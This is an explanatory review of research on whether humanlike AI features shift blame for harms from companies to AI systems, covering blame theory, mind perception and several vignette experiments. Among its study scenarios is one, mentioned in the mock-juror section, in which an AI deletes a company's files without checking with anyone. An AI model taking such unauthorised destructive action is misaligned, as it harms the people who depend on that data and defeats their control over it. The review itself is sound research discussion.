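# Humanlike AI and Who Gets Blamed When It Causes Harm

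## How people assign blame and what makes an AI seem human

Companies give many AI systems human features, such as a first name, a voice, a face or the use of "I". When such a system causes harm, people may blame the system itself as well as the companies and people involved. Psychologists, computer scientists and legal scholars study whether the human features change whom people blame. A common worry is that people will blame a humanlike machine when they should blame a company.

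Take an invented case. A pharmacy chain answers its telephone line with an AI assistant called Clara, which has a warm voice and greets returning customers by name. A customer asks whether a cold remedy is safe alongside her blood-pressure tablets. Clara's reply is "I'd be comfortable with that." She takes both and spends three nights in hospital. People could blame any of five parties:

- the AI, meaning Clara itself;
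- the programmers who trained and configured it;
- the developer, the company that built the system and employs those programmers;
- the deployer, here the pharmacy chain that put Clara on its telephone line;
- the user, who could have asked a pharmacist.

Here the user is also the victim, but the two can be different people. For *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote four cases for mock jurors, including a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, and listed the victim and the user separately. They asked about the deployer but not the developer, reasoning that the two can settle their shares by contract. For *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) asked about the company that developed the AI, so a finding about "the company" depends on which company the researchers meant.

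### Cause, blame, punishment and liability

A party is causally responsible if something it did, or failed to do, helped bring about the harm. Lawyers often ask whether the harm would have happened without that act. The customer who swallowed the tablets meets this test, as Clara does, but few people would blame the customer for trusting a pharmacy. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ask for separate ratings of causality and blame. They also ask how far each party could foresee the outcome, and how likely the outcome would have been without that party's contribution.

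Blaming someone for a harm involves finding them at fault, not just thinking they caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) describes blame as a response to something bad about a person or their behaviour, and counts beliefs, emotions and sanctions among the possible responses. Experiments on AI mostly measure the belief that someone or something is at fault for a harm. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, distinguish this judgment from anger, which people can feel about the weather, and from the judgment that an act was wrong. For example, a person can be sure that Clara's advice was wrong without knowing whom to blame for it.

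Punishment places a burden on the party at fault, and software does not bear that burden as a person would. Joo suggests that this makes AI systems convenient targets, because wrongly accusing Clara is less serious than wrongly accusing a person and has very few consequences for the accuser.

Liability is a legal duty to answer for a harm, usually by paying compensation. In the United States, a negligence claim generally requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, factual causation, a legally sufficient connection between the breach and the injury, and damages. Nguyen and colleagues explain that current tort law, the law of civil wrongs, does not treat an AI system as a legal person. The system cannot be a defendant or compensate a victim, so liability has to fall on a human or a corporation, however much people blame the machine. Carro and Lagnado describe two American teenagers who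 died by suicide, in 2024 and 2025, after forming intense, dependent relationships with chatbots. Their families blame the chatbots, but the lawsuits are against the companies that created the chatbots.

Malle and colleagues leave the word "responsibility" out of their theory of blame because earlier researchers had used it to mean causality, obligation, intention, fitness to be judged at all, or simply blame. A person can be responsible for an act without deserving blame, for example when they break a norm on purpose but for a good reason. Many AI researchers still ask participants about responsibility, and the participants may have any of these meanings in mind when they answer.

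### What people look for before they blame

The account that Malle and colleagues propose, the path model of blame, sets out what a person needs to know before blaming anyone, and in what order:

1. An event has broken a norm.
2. An agent, either a person or a group, caused the event.
3. The agent caused it either intentionally or unintentionally.
4. If intentionally, the agent's reasons either justify the act or fail to. If unintentionally, the agent either did or did not have an obligation to prevent the event and the capacity to prevent it.

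Capacity has two parts, being able to foresee the event and being physically able to stop it. People usually follow the steps in order but skip any whose answer they already know. In a school shooting, for example, they don't need to ask whether the shooter acted intentionally.

Clara's developer did not mean to hurt anyone, so an observer would judge it on its obligation and capacity to prevent the harm. A company that sells a health assistant has some obligation to prevent dangerous advice about medicines. Its capacity depends on whether it could have foreseen this error and caught it, for instance by testing Clara on common drug combinations. The same questions apply to the pharmacy chain and the customer, though her obligation to double-check a pharmacy's own telephone line seems weak.

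People must first decide whether Clara can be blamed at all. On the path model, an agent is open to moral judgment only if the norm applies to it and it can understand norms, remember them and intentionally adjust its behaviour. This is why people blame infants little or not at all. Malle and colleagues note that when a dog bites a child in a park, an observer may quickly look for an owner who should have prevented it. Someone who thinks of Clara as a tool, or as something like the dog, will look to the two companies instead. Someone who credits Clara with understanding has a reason to consider blaming Clara as well.

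In the model, the observer judges each party on its own causal role, obligation and capacity, so blame for Clara can rise while blame for the developer stays the same. The developer would be blamed less only if the observer also changed some belief about the developer, perhaps by concluding that Clara made its own decision and that no engineer could have foreseen it.

Other psychologists doubt that people assign blame in such an orderly way. Alicke, Rogers and Taylor (2018), in *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?*, argue that people first blame automatically, then revise their standards of evidence to support the blame. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to the path model, takes the middle position that judgments of blame and cause influence each other over repeated rounds. Malle and colleagues accept that emotion and motive play a part, but argue that social pressure limits the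 distortion, because people have to give grounds for blaming someone, though not for calling an act wrong.

This dispute affects how to interpret the research on AI. If blame can come first, a participant who already blames Clara may credit it with more foresight to justify the verdict. A correlation between seeing a mind in an AI and blaming it would then not show which caused the other.

### Anthropomorphism and the cues that invite it

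Anthropomorphism is an observer's inference that something that is not human has human traits, above all a humanlike mind. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, distinguish it from humanlikeness, the degree to which a system's design includes elements meant to mimic people. Much research on robots uses one word for both, which makes it hard to tell whether a reported effect came from the design or from what people inferred about it.

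A humanlike cue is a feature of a system, or of how someone describes it, that invites anthropomorphism. For chatbots, *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising...* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) lists first-person pronouns, phrases such as "I think" and "I feel", personas, emojis, names, voices and avatars. For descriptions, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) notes that verbs such as "say" encourage readers to take the grammatical subject for an intentional speaker. If a newspaper writes "Clara told her it was safe" about a chatbot, the verb "told" is a cue added by the newspaper rather than the designer.

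Phillips and de Visser point out that humanlike design can fail to make a machine seem human when its elements are incomplete or inconsistent, and that people sometimes see intentions or a personality in machines with no humanlike design at all.

The standard explanation of when people anthropomorphize comes from Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, who name three psychological causes.

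**Elicited agent knowledge.** People know more about humans than about any other kind of agent, and they use that knowledge to interpret unfamiliar things. *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts*, which applies the theory to AI characters, explains that humanlike appearance, behaviour and expression bring this knowledge to mind more easily. Small features such as eyes and a voice can be enough, according to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, a plain-language account of Epley's work.

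**Effectance motivation** is people's desire to understand and predict the things they deal with. When they cannot otherwise explain a machine's behavior, they can readily explain it by attributing human intentions to the machine.

**Sociality motivation.** People want company. Those who lack it are more likely to find social qualities in things that are not human.

A designer controls the first of these causes far more than the other two. A lonely caller and a busy one may hear the same voice and form different ideas of what is speaking. The second cause also suggests that an accident can itself encourage anthropomorphism when the failure is sudden and hard to explain.

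### Mind perception

Researchers usually measure anthropomorphism through mind perception, or how much mind people see in something. The most common version comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), an online survey about 13 characters that included a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Respondents compared the characters two at a time on one of 18 mental capacities or one of six personal judgments. Across 2,399 completed surveys, the capacities fell into two groups, experience and agency. Experience covers hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, joy and other feelings. Agency covers self-control, morality, memory, planning, communication, thought and the recognition of emotion. Respondents saw a great deal of agency in God but very little experience.

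To measure perceived capacity for planning, Gray and colleagues asked which of two characters was more capable of making plans and working toward a goal. For pain, they asked which was more capable of feeling physical or emotional pain. Studies of AI tend to use fewer items and ask for ratings instead of comparisons. Joo used five items, each rated from 1 to 7. Three concern agency: whether the AI is aware of its surroundings, can plan its actions and can make intentional decisions. The other two concern experience: whether it can feel emotions and whether it has a personality.

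Agency and experience relate to different moral judgments. Gray and colleagues asked people which of two characters would be more deserving of punishment if both had caused a person's death. The answers correlated strongly with agency (0.82, where 1 is a perfect match) and only weakly with experience (0.22). The pattern reversed when they asked which character it would be more painful to harm (0.85 for experience and 0.26 for agency). These correlations are across 13 characters, only one of them a machine, and the first question was about punishment rather than blame. They still suggest that a cue implying Clara can plan could expose it to blame, while a cue implying it can feel could make people want to protect it.

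Joo argues that perceived feeling should also affect blame, because understanding what an act does to other people depends on social and emotional abilities. Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, reason that feelings could make a robot's bad decision look emotionally motivated and so increase its responsibility. They also reason that agency could reduce the robot's responsibility when the cause of a failure is unclear, since people may find it hard to believe that an intelligent machine made the mistake.

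The two-part scheme is open to question. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, call it premature to conclude that people divide mental life into experience and agency. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) describes a three-dimensional version that splits agency into planning capacities and cognitive capacities such as self-control. It also notes that people see less mind in AI systems than in living things, and that the amount varies with role and context. People would therefore see relatively little mind in Clara at first.

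### The chain under test and three predictions

Together these theories suggest a chain of effects:

humanlike cue → perceived mind → blame on the AI → blame on the company

Each link can fail independently of the others. Callers may hear "Clara" as a brand name and see no mind behind it. They may see a mind but not blame it if they think it could not have foreseen the harm. They may also blame Clara heavily without blaming the developer any less. A cue can also affect blame without any of these steps, if people resent a company for making software act like a nurse.

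Researchers have made three competing predictions about how humanlike design affects blame. Critics of such design worry about blame transfer. Joo explains that an AI that seems to have a mind looks fit to share the blame, whereas people see an AI without one as controlled by others, who must answer for it. If transfer is common, it could contribute to a responsibility gap, in which no person seems fairly answerable for a harm. Blame addition follows more naturally from the path model, since an observer can find fault with Clara without changing any belief about the developer. Under blame softening, the humanlike manner makes people more lenient toward both the product and its maker.

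| Prediction | Blame on the AI | Blame on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Blame transfer | Rises | Falls |
| Blame addition | Rises | Stays the same or rises |
| Blame softening | Falls | Falls |

Much of the evidence comes from vignette studies, in which participants read a short story such as Clara's and judge the parties in it. Typically, some participants read a version with a humanlike cue and others read the same story without it, so researchers can attribute a difference in blame to the cue.

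On a fixed-sum scale, participants divide 100 percent of the responsibility among the parties. In one study, Joo asked them to divide it among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. Every extra point for the AI has to come from another party, whether or not participants think better of that party. On an independent scale, participants rate each party separately, for example from 1 to 7 on how much the company that developed the AI is at fault. One rating can rise without another falling, and all of them can fall at once.

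## The view that humanlike design moves blame from the company to the AI

Much of the case for blame transfer comes from writers on AI ethics, who reason from how people treat agents in general. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger and colleagues (2021) describe an "accountability shift" in which people who see intent, agency and an identity in a language model may hold it responsible for its output and lose sight of the developers' responsibilities. They present the harms of anthropomorphism as an anticipated risk whose likelihood researchers still have to establish. They also note that people respond more socially to humanlike chatbots even when they know the chatbots are not human. If blame works the same way, the pharmacy customer could hold Clara responsible while knowing Clara is not a person.

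Placani (2024), in *Anthropomorphism in AI*, argues that people who see an AI as humanlike credit it with humanlike agency, the capacity to act on intentions. This makes the AI look like a moral agent, which people can sensibly praise or blame. People may then hold the AI alone responsible, and the owners, developers and governments that should answer for it may escape responsibility. Placani considers this reasoning a fallacy, because current AI systems have no beliefs or desires behind their behaviour and cannot understand blame.

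Placani adds that an AI that seems to choose its own goals also seems to be outside human control. On the path model, people who believe this could blame the company less because they would think it couldn't have prevented the harm.

Freire and colleagues worry that people will blame a crash on a self-driving car's "poor judgment" even though the developers, the company or the operators are responsible. In the extreme case, they write, companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". They also argue that phrases such as "the AI decided" hide the human decisions behind a system, including how a business bought and configured it. Ferrario and colleagues found a similar concern in the literature on chatbots, that giving them a human role can obscure who is responsible for their advice, particularly in mental health care.

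Joo cites a case from 2020, when Stanford Medical Center gave early COVID-19 vaccine doses to only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, while some administrators and remote workers were selected. Its leaders apologised and attributed the oversight to "very complex algorithms". At the protest that followed, some people chanted "Algorithm sucks" and others held signs reading "We don't trust them", presumably meaning the leaders, so blaming the algorithm had not cleared everyone in charge.

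These arguments combine two claims that need different tests. People may forget about the company once they have a named culprit, or they may consider the company and find it less at fault. Most experiments ask every participant how much the company is at fault, which reminds them of the company. These experiments can therefore show whether people judge the company less harshly, but not whether they would have overlooked it.

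### Perceived mind and the company's share

Joo predicted that seeing a mind in an AI would lead people to blame the AI more and some human party less, but did not predict which party. The three studies used participants from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research.

In Study 1, 180 people each read three of five stories based on real incidents. In one, an AI called Mia organises a man's photographs and tags his African American friends as gorillas. In others, an AI shows violent videos to children or puts high-status people first for vaccines. Participants rated how much mind the AI had and divided 100 percent of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. Joo tested whether people who saw more mind in the AI divided responsibility differently. The study did not compare humanlike and plain versions of the AI.

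Each additional point of perceived mind, on a scale from 1 to 7, was associated with 3.81 more percentage points of responsibility for the AI and 2.95 fewer for the company. The programmer's and the government's shares did not fall significantly. The AI's share was small throughout, averaging 7.8 percent, compared with 34.8 percent for the company and 40.5 percent for the programmer.

On a fixed-sum scale, giving the AI more points means giving someone else fewer, but not necessarily the company. Joo's published correlations and standard deviations allow a rough estimate of who lost points. For every extra point that participants gave the AI, they gave the company about 0.62 fewer, the government 0.21 fewer and the programmer 0.18 fewer. If each party had lost points in proportion to its average share, the company would have lost 0.38 and the programmer 0.44. The company lost more than its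 proportional share, which supports the transfer view.

Joo suggests that companies benefit because their complex, opaque structures make people less sure what a company did. A programmer's part in building the AI is much clearer, which makes it hard to claim that the AI acted independently.

Study 1 cannot show that perceived mind caused any of this. People who see minds in software may differ from others in other ways, such as how they feel about large companies. Participants may also have blamed the AI first and seen more of a mind in it as a result.

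The published text of Study 1 also contains a probable error. It gives a positive coefficient, 4.09, relating perceived experience to the company's responsibility, which would mean that people who saw more feeling in the AI blamed the company more. But the same coefficient, standard error and confidence interval appear a few lines earlier for the AI's responsibility. The correlation between perceived experience and the company's share is negative (-0.23), and Joo interprets the overall result as a fall in the company's blame. The 4.09 is therefore poor evidence that perceived feeling increases a company's blame.

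### Giving the AI a biography

To test for cause and effect, Joo ran Study 2 as an experiment with 163 participants. Some read about Tay, an AI that a university developed to allocate COVID-19 vaccines. The story described Tay as a tall 30-year-old man who enjoys reading and hiking, has a dog and loves *Star Wars*. Others read about an AI with no name or biography. A second story, about an AI that censors important news, had the same two versions. This time participants rated fault on independent scales, from 1 (not at all at fault) to 7 (very much at fault).

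The biography worked as a cue, raising the average rating of the AI's mind from 2.31 to 3.03. It also raised blame on the AI from 2.36 to 3.03, a statistically significant increase. Blame on the company rose from 5.63 to 6.04, and blame on the programmers rose from 5.78 to 6.13, but neither increase was statistically significant.

Although the change in the company's rating was not statistically significant, the data are evidence against more than a trivial fall. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a fall of just 0.04 points on a 7-point scale to a rise of 0.83. The rating was also close to the top of the scale, so it had far more room to fall than to rise. In these two stories, the results fit blame addition much better than blame transfer.

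The two versions differed in wording as well as biography. In the humanlike version, Tay "determined" the order of vaccination, while in the plain version the university's program "was used to determine" it. The plain wording presents the AI as a tool that someone else used rather than as the one deciding. The biography, the wording or both could explain why the AI received more blame in the humanlike version.

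In Studies 1 and 2 the stories gave only the AI a clear role, which might have drawn blame towards it. For Study 3, Joo wrote a story that named the other parties. A company called Videy planned and funded a video AI, complying with government policy. A programmer called Hana developed it, and Videy's AI management team made the final decisions about which videos were safe for children. The AI then showed a violent cartoon to a three-year-old girl. In the humanlike version the AI was Tony, "a fun-loving guy" who plays the guitar. In the plain version it was "the AI" or "the algorithm". The 101 participants went back to dividing 100 percent of the responsibility, with these average results:

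| Party | Plain version | Humanlike version | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.82% | 10.20% | +4.38 |
| Company | 29.46% | 23.20% | -6.26 |
| AI management team | 31.02% | 30.14% | -0.88 |
| Programmer | 22.54% | 25.37% | +2.83 |
| Government | 11.16% | 11.10% | -0.06 |

This is the clearest experimental result in favour of transfer, since the AI's share of the blame rose and the company's fell, but it is statistically weak. Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in one chosen direction and so halve the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the description had no effect. The p-values were .04 for the AI and .045 for the company, just under the conventional threshold of .05. Standard two-tailed tests would give about .08 and .09. A one-tailed test is defensible for the AI, because the difference was in the same direction in both earlier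 studies, but it is harder to justify for the company, whose blame had tended to rise in Study 2.

A confidence interval calculated from the published averages, assuming groups of equal size, runs from a fall of about 13.5 points in the company's share of the blame to a rise of about 1 point. The estimated fall of 6.26 points may well be too large. In Study 1, a difference in perceived mind as large as the one Tony's description produced (0.84 points) went with a fall of only about 2.5 points in the company's share, although the stories and the list of parties were different.

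Some of the blame the company lost also went to people connected with it. The management team belonged to Videy, and Hana, the programmer, built the product Videy had paid for. Together, the company, the management team and the programmer received 83.0 percent of the blame in the plain version and 78.7 percent in the humanlike one, a fall of 4.3 points. The humanlike description may have led people to blame the programmer a little more and the company less, although the change for the programmer was not significant. Even in the humanlike version, the company's own share was more than twice the AI's.

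Study 3 also cannot separate the effect of humanlike presentation from the effect of what people believe the system can do. Besides the name and the guitar, the humanlike version included a statement that Tony had "situational awareness and can make intentional decisions". On the path model, intention and awareness bear directly on blame, so a participant who accepted the statement had a reason to blame Tony apart from its humanlike manner. Clara's callers hear a warm voice and a first name, but nobody tells them that Clara can form intentions.

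Joo collected the data for all three studies between January 11 and February 18, 2022, more than nine months before the release of ChatGPT. Few participants could have held a long, fluent conversation with an AI system by then. The studies therefore cannot show whether later experience has made people more willing to see a mind in such systems, or more aware that companies build and adjust them.

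### How the scale affects the answer

In Joo's studies, the company's blame fell only when participants had to divide a fixed total of blame. Joo urges caution because an earlier experiment by Dong and Bocian produced a similar discrepancy between scales with a fixed total and scales without one.

Study 2 can illustrate how a fixed-sum scale might turn blame addition into apparent blame transfer. The company's share of all the blame is its rating divided by the sum of the four ratings:

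company's share = company ÷ (AI + programmers + company + government)

This is about 30.0 percent (5.63 ÷ 18.79) in the plain version and about 29.6 percent (6.04 ÷ 20.43) in the humanlike version.

| Party | Rating, plain | Rating, humanlike | Converted share, plain | Converted share, humanlike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 12.6% | 14.8% |
| Programmers | 5.78 | 6.13 | 30.8% | 30.0% |
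| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 30.0% | 29.6% |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 26.7% | 25.6% |

Every party's rating rose, but every party's share of the total fell except the AI's. The company's rating rose by about 7 percent and the total by about 9 percent, so the company's share shrank. Someone who saw only the shares could conclude that the AI had taken blame off the company, even though participants had rated the company as slightly more at fault.

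The conversion to percentages is only an illustration, because nobody in Study 2 divided up 100 percent of the blame, and people might not divide it in proportion to their ratings. The scale starts at 1, so even a party rated as blameless adds a point to the total. Subtracting 1 from every rating changes the figures but not the pattern, and the company's share then falls from 31.3 to 30.7 percent.

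The illustration accounts for little of the drop in Study 3. The converted share falls by less than half a point, whereas the company's share in Study 3 fell by more than six points. The rest of the drop could reflect chance, the change of story, the claim that Tony could make intentional decisions, or a real tendency to excuse the company.

Joo interprets the discrepancy differently, suggesting that a fixed total made participants consider each party's role more carefully, while separate ratings made it harder to tell the parties apart. This explanation has some merit, since rating everyone as highly at fault takes little thought. But participants in Study 2 did tell the parties apart, rating the AI's fault at about 3 out of 7 and the company's at about 6. The biography also raised the AI's rating more than any other party's.

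When several parties must split a fixed sum, their shares of the blame matter because a smaller share for the company means it pays less. Nguyen and colleagues asked their mock jurors for percentages because American juries assign fault that way. The separate rating matters more for judging whether the public still thinks a company behaved badly enough to deserve a boycott or an investigation. Blame doesn't have to add up to 100 percent, since a person can hold both a reckless driver and a negligent mechanic fully at fault for the same crash.

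Rankings share the weakness of fixed-sum scales, because the AI can move up only if another party moves down. They can also miss a large change in blame that leaves the order unchanged. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible. In one case, a restaurant chatbot gave a customer wrong information about allergens, which led to a life-threatening reaction. The ranking treated the developer and deployer as one party, so it could not show blame moving between them.

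### Trust in the AI and responsibility for its maker

*The effects of AI anthropomorphism on trust and responsibility* (Mello and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence for transfer. In the first study, 309 people talked with a chatbot that used either more or less humanlike language. People trusted the more humanlike version more on every measure, both self-reported and behavioural. How well the chatbot seemed to respond to people's feelings (its emotional attunement) statistically accounted for the whole effect on trusting behaviour.

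In the second study, 430 participants each read six descriptions of an AI home assistant that did both good and bad things. The descriptions presented the assistant as highly humanlike, slightly humanlike or not humanlike at all. Participants then rated the responsibility of several parties, including the company that created the assistant. They blamed the AI more when it was described as humanlike, as in Joo's experiments. Mello and colleagues also found that participants who attributed more responsibility to the AI attributed less to the company, with a correlation of -0.68. They call this strong evidence of displaced responsibility and warn that it gives companies a perverse incentive to make products humanlike.

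The correlation is strikingly large, but it compares participants with one another, so it does not show that the humanlike descriptions made them hold the company less responsible. Some people may see any AI product as largely independent of its maker, however it is described, while others may always hold the company responsible. Those differences would produce a negative correlation even if the descriptions had no effect on how anyone judged the company.

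In an invented example, three people read a plain description and rate the blame they assign to the AI and the company from 1 to 7. Their ratings, with the AI's first, are 1 and 7, 2 and 6, and 3 and 5. Three others read a humanlike description and give 2 and 7, 3 and 6, and 4 and 5. The humanlike description raises the AI's average from 2 to 3 and leaves the company's at 6, which is blame addition. Across all six people, the correlation between the two ratings is still -0.85.

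How to interpret the correlation of -0.68 also depends on the scale. If participants divided a fixed total, a negative correlation would be partly automatic. With only two parties it would be exactly -1, because every point for one is a point less for the other. With more parties whose shares vary equally, the average correlation would be -1 ÷ (number of parties - 1), or -0.5 for three parties and -0.33 for four. On independent scales nothing forces the correlation below zero, so -0.68 would be much more informative about how people think. In their abstract, Mello and colleagues call the answers "ratings of responsibility", which suggests independent scales but doesn't confirm them.

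Participants in the second study saw one of three levels of humanlike description, so comparing the company's average rating at each level would directly test whether the descriptions moved blame from the company to the AI or only added to the AI's blame. The abstract reports how the descriptions affected the AI's blame but gives only the correlation for the company. It also describes the six actions as a mix of good and bad. Responsibility for a good action is credit, and people may divide credit between an AI and its maker differently from blame.

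The finding about trust still matters for the transfer view because a humanlike manner could lead to more accidents, even if the company's blame for each one stays the same. Someone who trusts Clara because it sounds caring is more likely to follow its advice and come to harm.

### Other evidence on companies' blame

Carro and Lagnado tested one step in the transfer argument, that people who see agency in an AI blame its developer less. They varied how much agency the AI had in a story and asked participants to rate the blame of each party separately. Blame for the AI and the human user changed significantly between the low-agency and medium-agency versions, but blame for the developer did not. Participants judged the developer much the same whether it had ignored the results of its evaluations for profit or had never carried them out. Carro and Lagnado conclude that people still tend to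 hold developers causally responsible even when they see the AI as the main cause.

Their experiments varied what the AI did and could do, not whether it had a name or a friendly manner. A humanlike cue could still affect a developer's blame in another way, for instance by making people like the product. But the argument from Placani depends on agency, and in these experiments giving the AI more agency did not protect the developer from blame.

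Nguyen and colleagues looked for the link that earlier work had found between perceived mind and blame on the AI. Of the 190 mock jurors who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI at least some fault. The amount of fault jurors assigned to the AI correlated only weakly with how much mind they saw in AI (0.12 for agency and 0.11 for experience), and neither correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero. The equivalent correlations in Joo's Study 1 were 0.36 and 0.39.

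The studies asked about different AI systems, which could explain the gap. Joo asked about the mind of the AI in the story, which participants had just seen cause harm. Nguyen and colleagues asked at the end about the AI systems participants used in daily life, and two-thirds of participants said those systems had no capacity for pain or pleasure. A person who sees no mind in their own chatbot might still see one in a fictional system that deletes a company's files. Even so, the weak result suggests that a general habit of anthropomorphizing AI explains little of why people blame it.

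The mock jurors blamed the AI more often when the deployer was also involved. In the two cases where the researchers had written the deployer as a contributing cause, 37 and 40 percent of answers gave the AI some fault, compared with 10 and 16 percent where the deployer had made no causal contribution. If people mainly blamed an AI in place of the company behind it, the pattern might be reversed. This is only weak evidence, because the cases differed in many other respects, including what the AI itself did.

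The jurors' written reasons show that people who blame an AI can hold opposite views of the company. In the case about deleted business data, one juror gave the AI 65 percent of the fault because it had acted without checking with anyone. This juror saw no reason to blame the company separately, since it had not been directly involved in the deletion, which is very close to the reasoning Placani describes. Another juror gave the AI 35 percent in the same case but added that the AI could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

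## The view that companies keep their blame and users lose theirs

Someone who blames an AI for a harm can still blame its makers just as much. On average, participants in Joo's Study 2 blamed the humanlike AI more without blaming the company any less. Supporters of blame addition can also cite experiments in which companies and developers kept their blame, and others in which the person using the machine lost some. Most of these experiments varied what the machine did or who controlled it, rather than whether it had a name, a face or a voice.

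### Harm that a machine causes on purpose

If companies get less blame when their AI seems to make its own choices, the effect should be largest when the AI chooses to hurt someone. *Moral Judgments in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Fosso Wamba, 2022) reports three experiments on this kind of case. Participants read about Lucy, who maintains robots at a car-parts factory, and George, a robot that can learn and recognise faces. In the first experiment (276 people), George kills Lucy. In the second (186 people), George cuts her, and she is soon back at work. In the third (151 people), George stops following her commands, and the company loses about 20 percent of its profit for the quarter.

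In one version of each story, George malfunctions and causes the harm accidentally. In another, George has learned to work faster without Lucy and causes the harm intentionally. Participants separately rated how much each party deserved blame, condemnation and punishment, on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the average rating for the accident, then for the intentional harm.

| Harm | AI | Company | Development team |
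|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 2.93 → 4.35 | 5.52 → 5.33 | 5.94 → 6.13 |
| Minor injury | 2.00 → 4.30 | 4.32 → 4.80 | 4.86 → 5.39 |
| Lost profit | 2.37 → 3.57 | 3.98 → 4.57 | 4.56 → 5.46 |

The company owns the factory and deployed the robot, and the development team built it. Blame on George rose in all three experiments. In the experiment where Lucy died, blame on the company and the developers did not change significantly. Both rose in the other two experiments, which is the stronger form of blame addition. The company's increase in the third experiment is borderline, because the published test statistic gives a p-value of about .053, not "below .05" as reported. The company was also the victim in that experiment, but people still blamed it more when the robot had acted on purpose.

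These results weigh against Placani's argument that an AI with its own goals will seem to be outside human control. A robot that kills a worker to save time seems about as independent as a machine can, but participants still blamed its developers the most. Participants may have thought that someone should have foreseen and prevented what a learning machine would do.

The ratings also showed no sign of the trade-off that Mello and colleagues reported between blaming the AI and blaming the company (a correlation of -0.68). The correlation between blaming George and blaming the company was 0.04 in the first experiment, 0.18 in the second and 0.29 in the third. Some people may give everyone high ratings, which would push these correlations up. Still, if blaming the AI usually meant excusing the company, the correlations should be negative.

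The second experiment illustrates the fixed-sum problem more clearly than Joo's ratings do. The company's rating rose by about half a point, but its share of the three ratings combined fell from 38.6 to 33.1 percent because blame on George more than doubled. If people had divided a fixed 100 points in proportion to their ratings, the company would have appeared to lose more than five points of blame even though people blamed it more.

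Sullivan and Fosso Wamba called the robot "George" and "he" in every version, so they did not vary humanlike presentation, but they did measure perceived mind. In the first two experiments, people who read about intentional harm thought George was more capable of feeling, and this statistically accounted for part of the extra blame they put on the robot. Perceived agency did not account for the extra blame, although Gray and colleagues had found that agency was the better predictor of who deserves punishment. As in Joo's Study 1, people could have blamed the robot first and seen more feeling in it as a result.

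Perceived mind was at most weakly correlated with blame for the company and the developers, with correlations from about zero to -0.16. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba conclude that seeing a mind in an AI does not influence blame for anyone else. That is slightly too strong, because a correlation of -0.16 is in the direction expected if blame transfers from humans to the AI, though it accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation in blame.

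### What people expect of developers and deployers

In the path model, blame for an unintended harm depends partly on obligation. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, asked participants about obligation directly. In their first study (209 people), a technology firm uses an AI system that rejects a job applicant. In the second and third (406 and 538 people), a hospital uses one that classifies an emergency patient as non-critical. After a long wait, the patient either sees a doctor or dies.

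Participants rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the AI, its developer and its "user" deserved, and how responsible each was for ensuring that the decision was correct. The "user" was the firm or hospital that deployed the AI, not an individual. Across the three studies, the average responsibility rating ranged from 2.66 to 3.27 for the AI, 4.10 to 4.40 for the developer, and 4.03 to 4.93 for the deployer. People who are willing to blame an AI can therefore still expect the organisations behind it to make sure it works properly.

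Participants also seemed to judge each party on what it controls. Those who read that the AI had rejected the applicant because she was a woman blamed the developer and the firm more than other participants did, but they did not blame the AI more. When the patient died, blame rose most for the hospital, which had chosen to rely on the system. Lima and colleagues suggest that developers control how a system reaches its decisions and deployers control where it can do damage.

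The participants also explained their ratings of the AI's blame in their own words. Lima and colleagues sorted 993 of these explanations by theme and compared the ratings that went with them. People who pointed to the AI's own part in the decision blamed the AI 1.77 points more than people who did not. They also blamed the developer 0.33 points more, and blamed the deployer about as much as the others did. If blame had shifted from the developer to the AI, they should have blamed the developer less.

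Lima and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Some people may not distinguish between an AI and its developer, so blaming one means blaming the other. Others may see the developer as a supervisor who has to answer for a subordinate. The researchers did not assign participants' views, so the comparison cannot show that blaming the AI led people to blame the developer more. The stories in these studies also included no humanlike cues and just called the machine an AI system.

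### When a machine replaces a person

*Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, a 2025 Cognitive Science Society conference paper by Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, tested whether people hold someone more answerable for a machine than for a human employee. The 298 participants read about a clinician called Carol, who recommends a mental health service to a patient. The patient uses it and harms herself a few hours later. In one version, the therapist is BeBetter, an AI assistant from a company that Alex founded. In the other, the therapist is Ben, who works on a helpline that Alex founded and where Alex is the lead trainer.

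Participants rated how much they blamed the therapist, Alex and Carol, each on a scale from 0 to 100. When Ben was uncaring, they blamed him much more than Alex or Carol. When BeBetter was uncaring, they did not blame it significantly more than either of them. Participants blamed BeBetter and Ben to a similar degree, but they gave the three parties more blame in total when the therapist was an AI. This suggests that people blame those around an AI more than those around a human employee.

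Judgments of foresight help explain this. When BeBetter followed a script or was uncaring, participants thought Alex could foresee the outcome better than the AI could, but when Ben was uncaring, they thought he could foresee it better than Alex. A trainer may not know how an employee will behave on a particular call, whereas people seem to expect a developer to know what the product will do.

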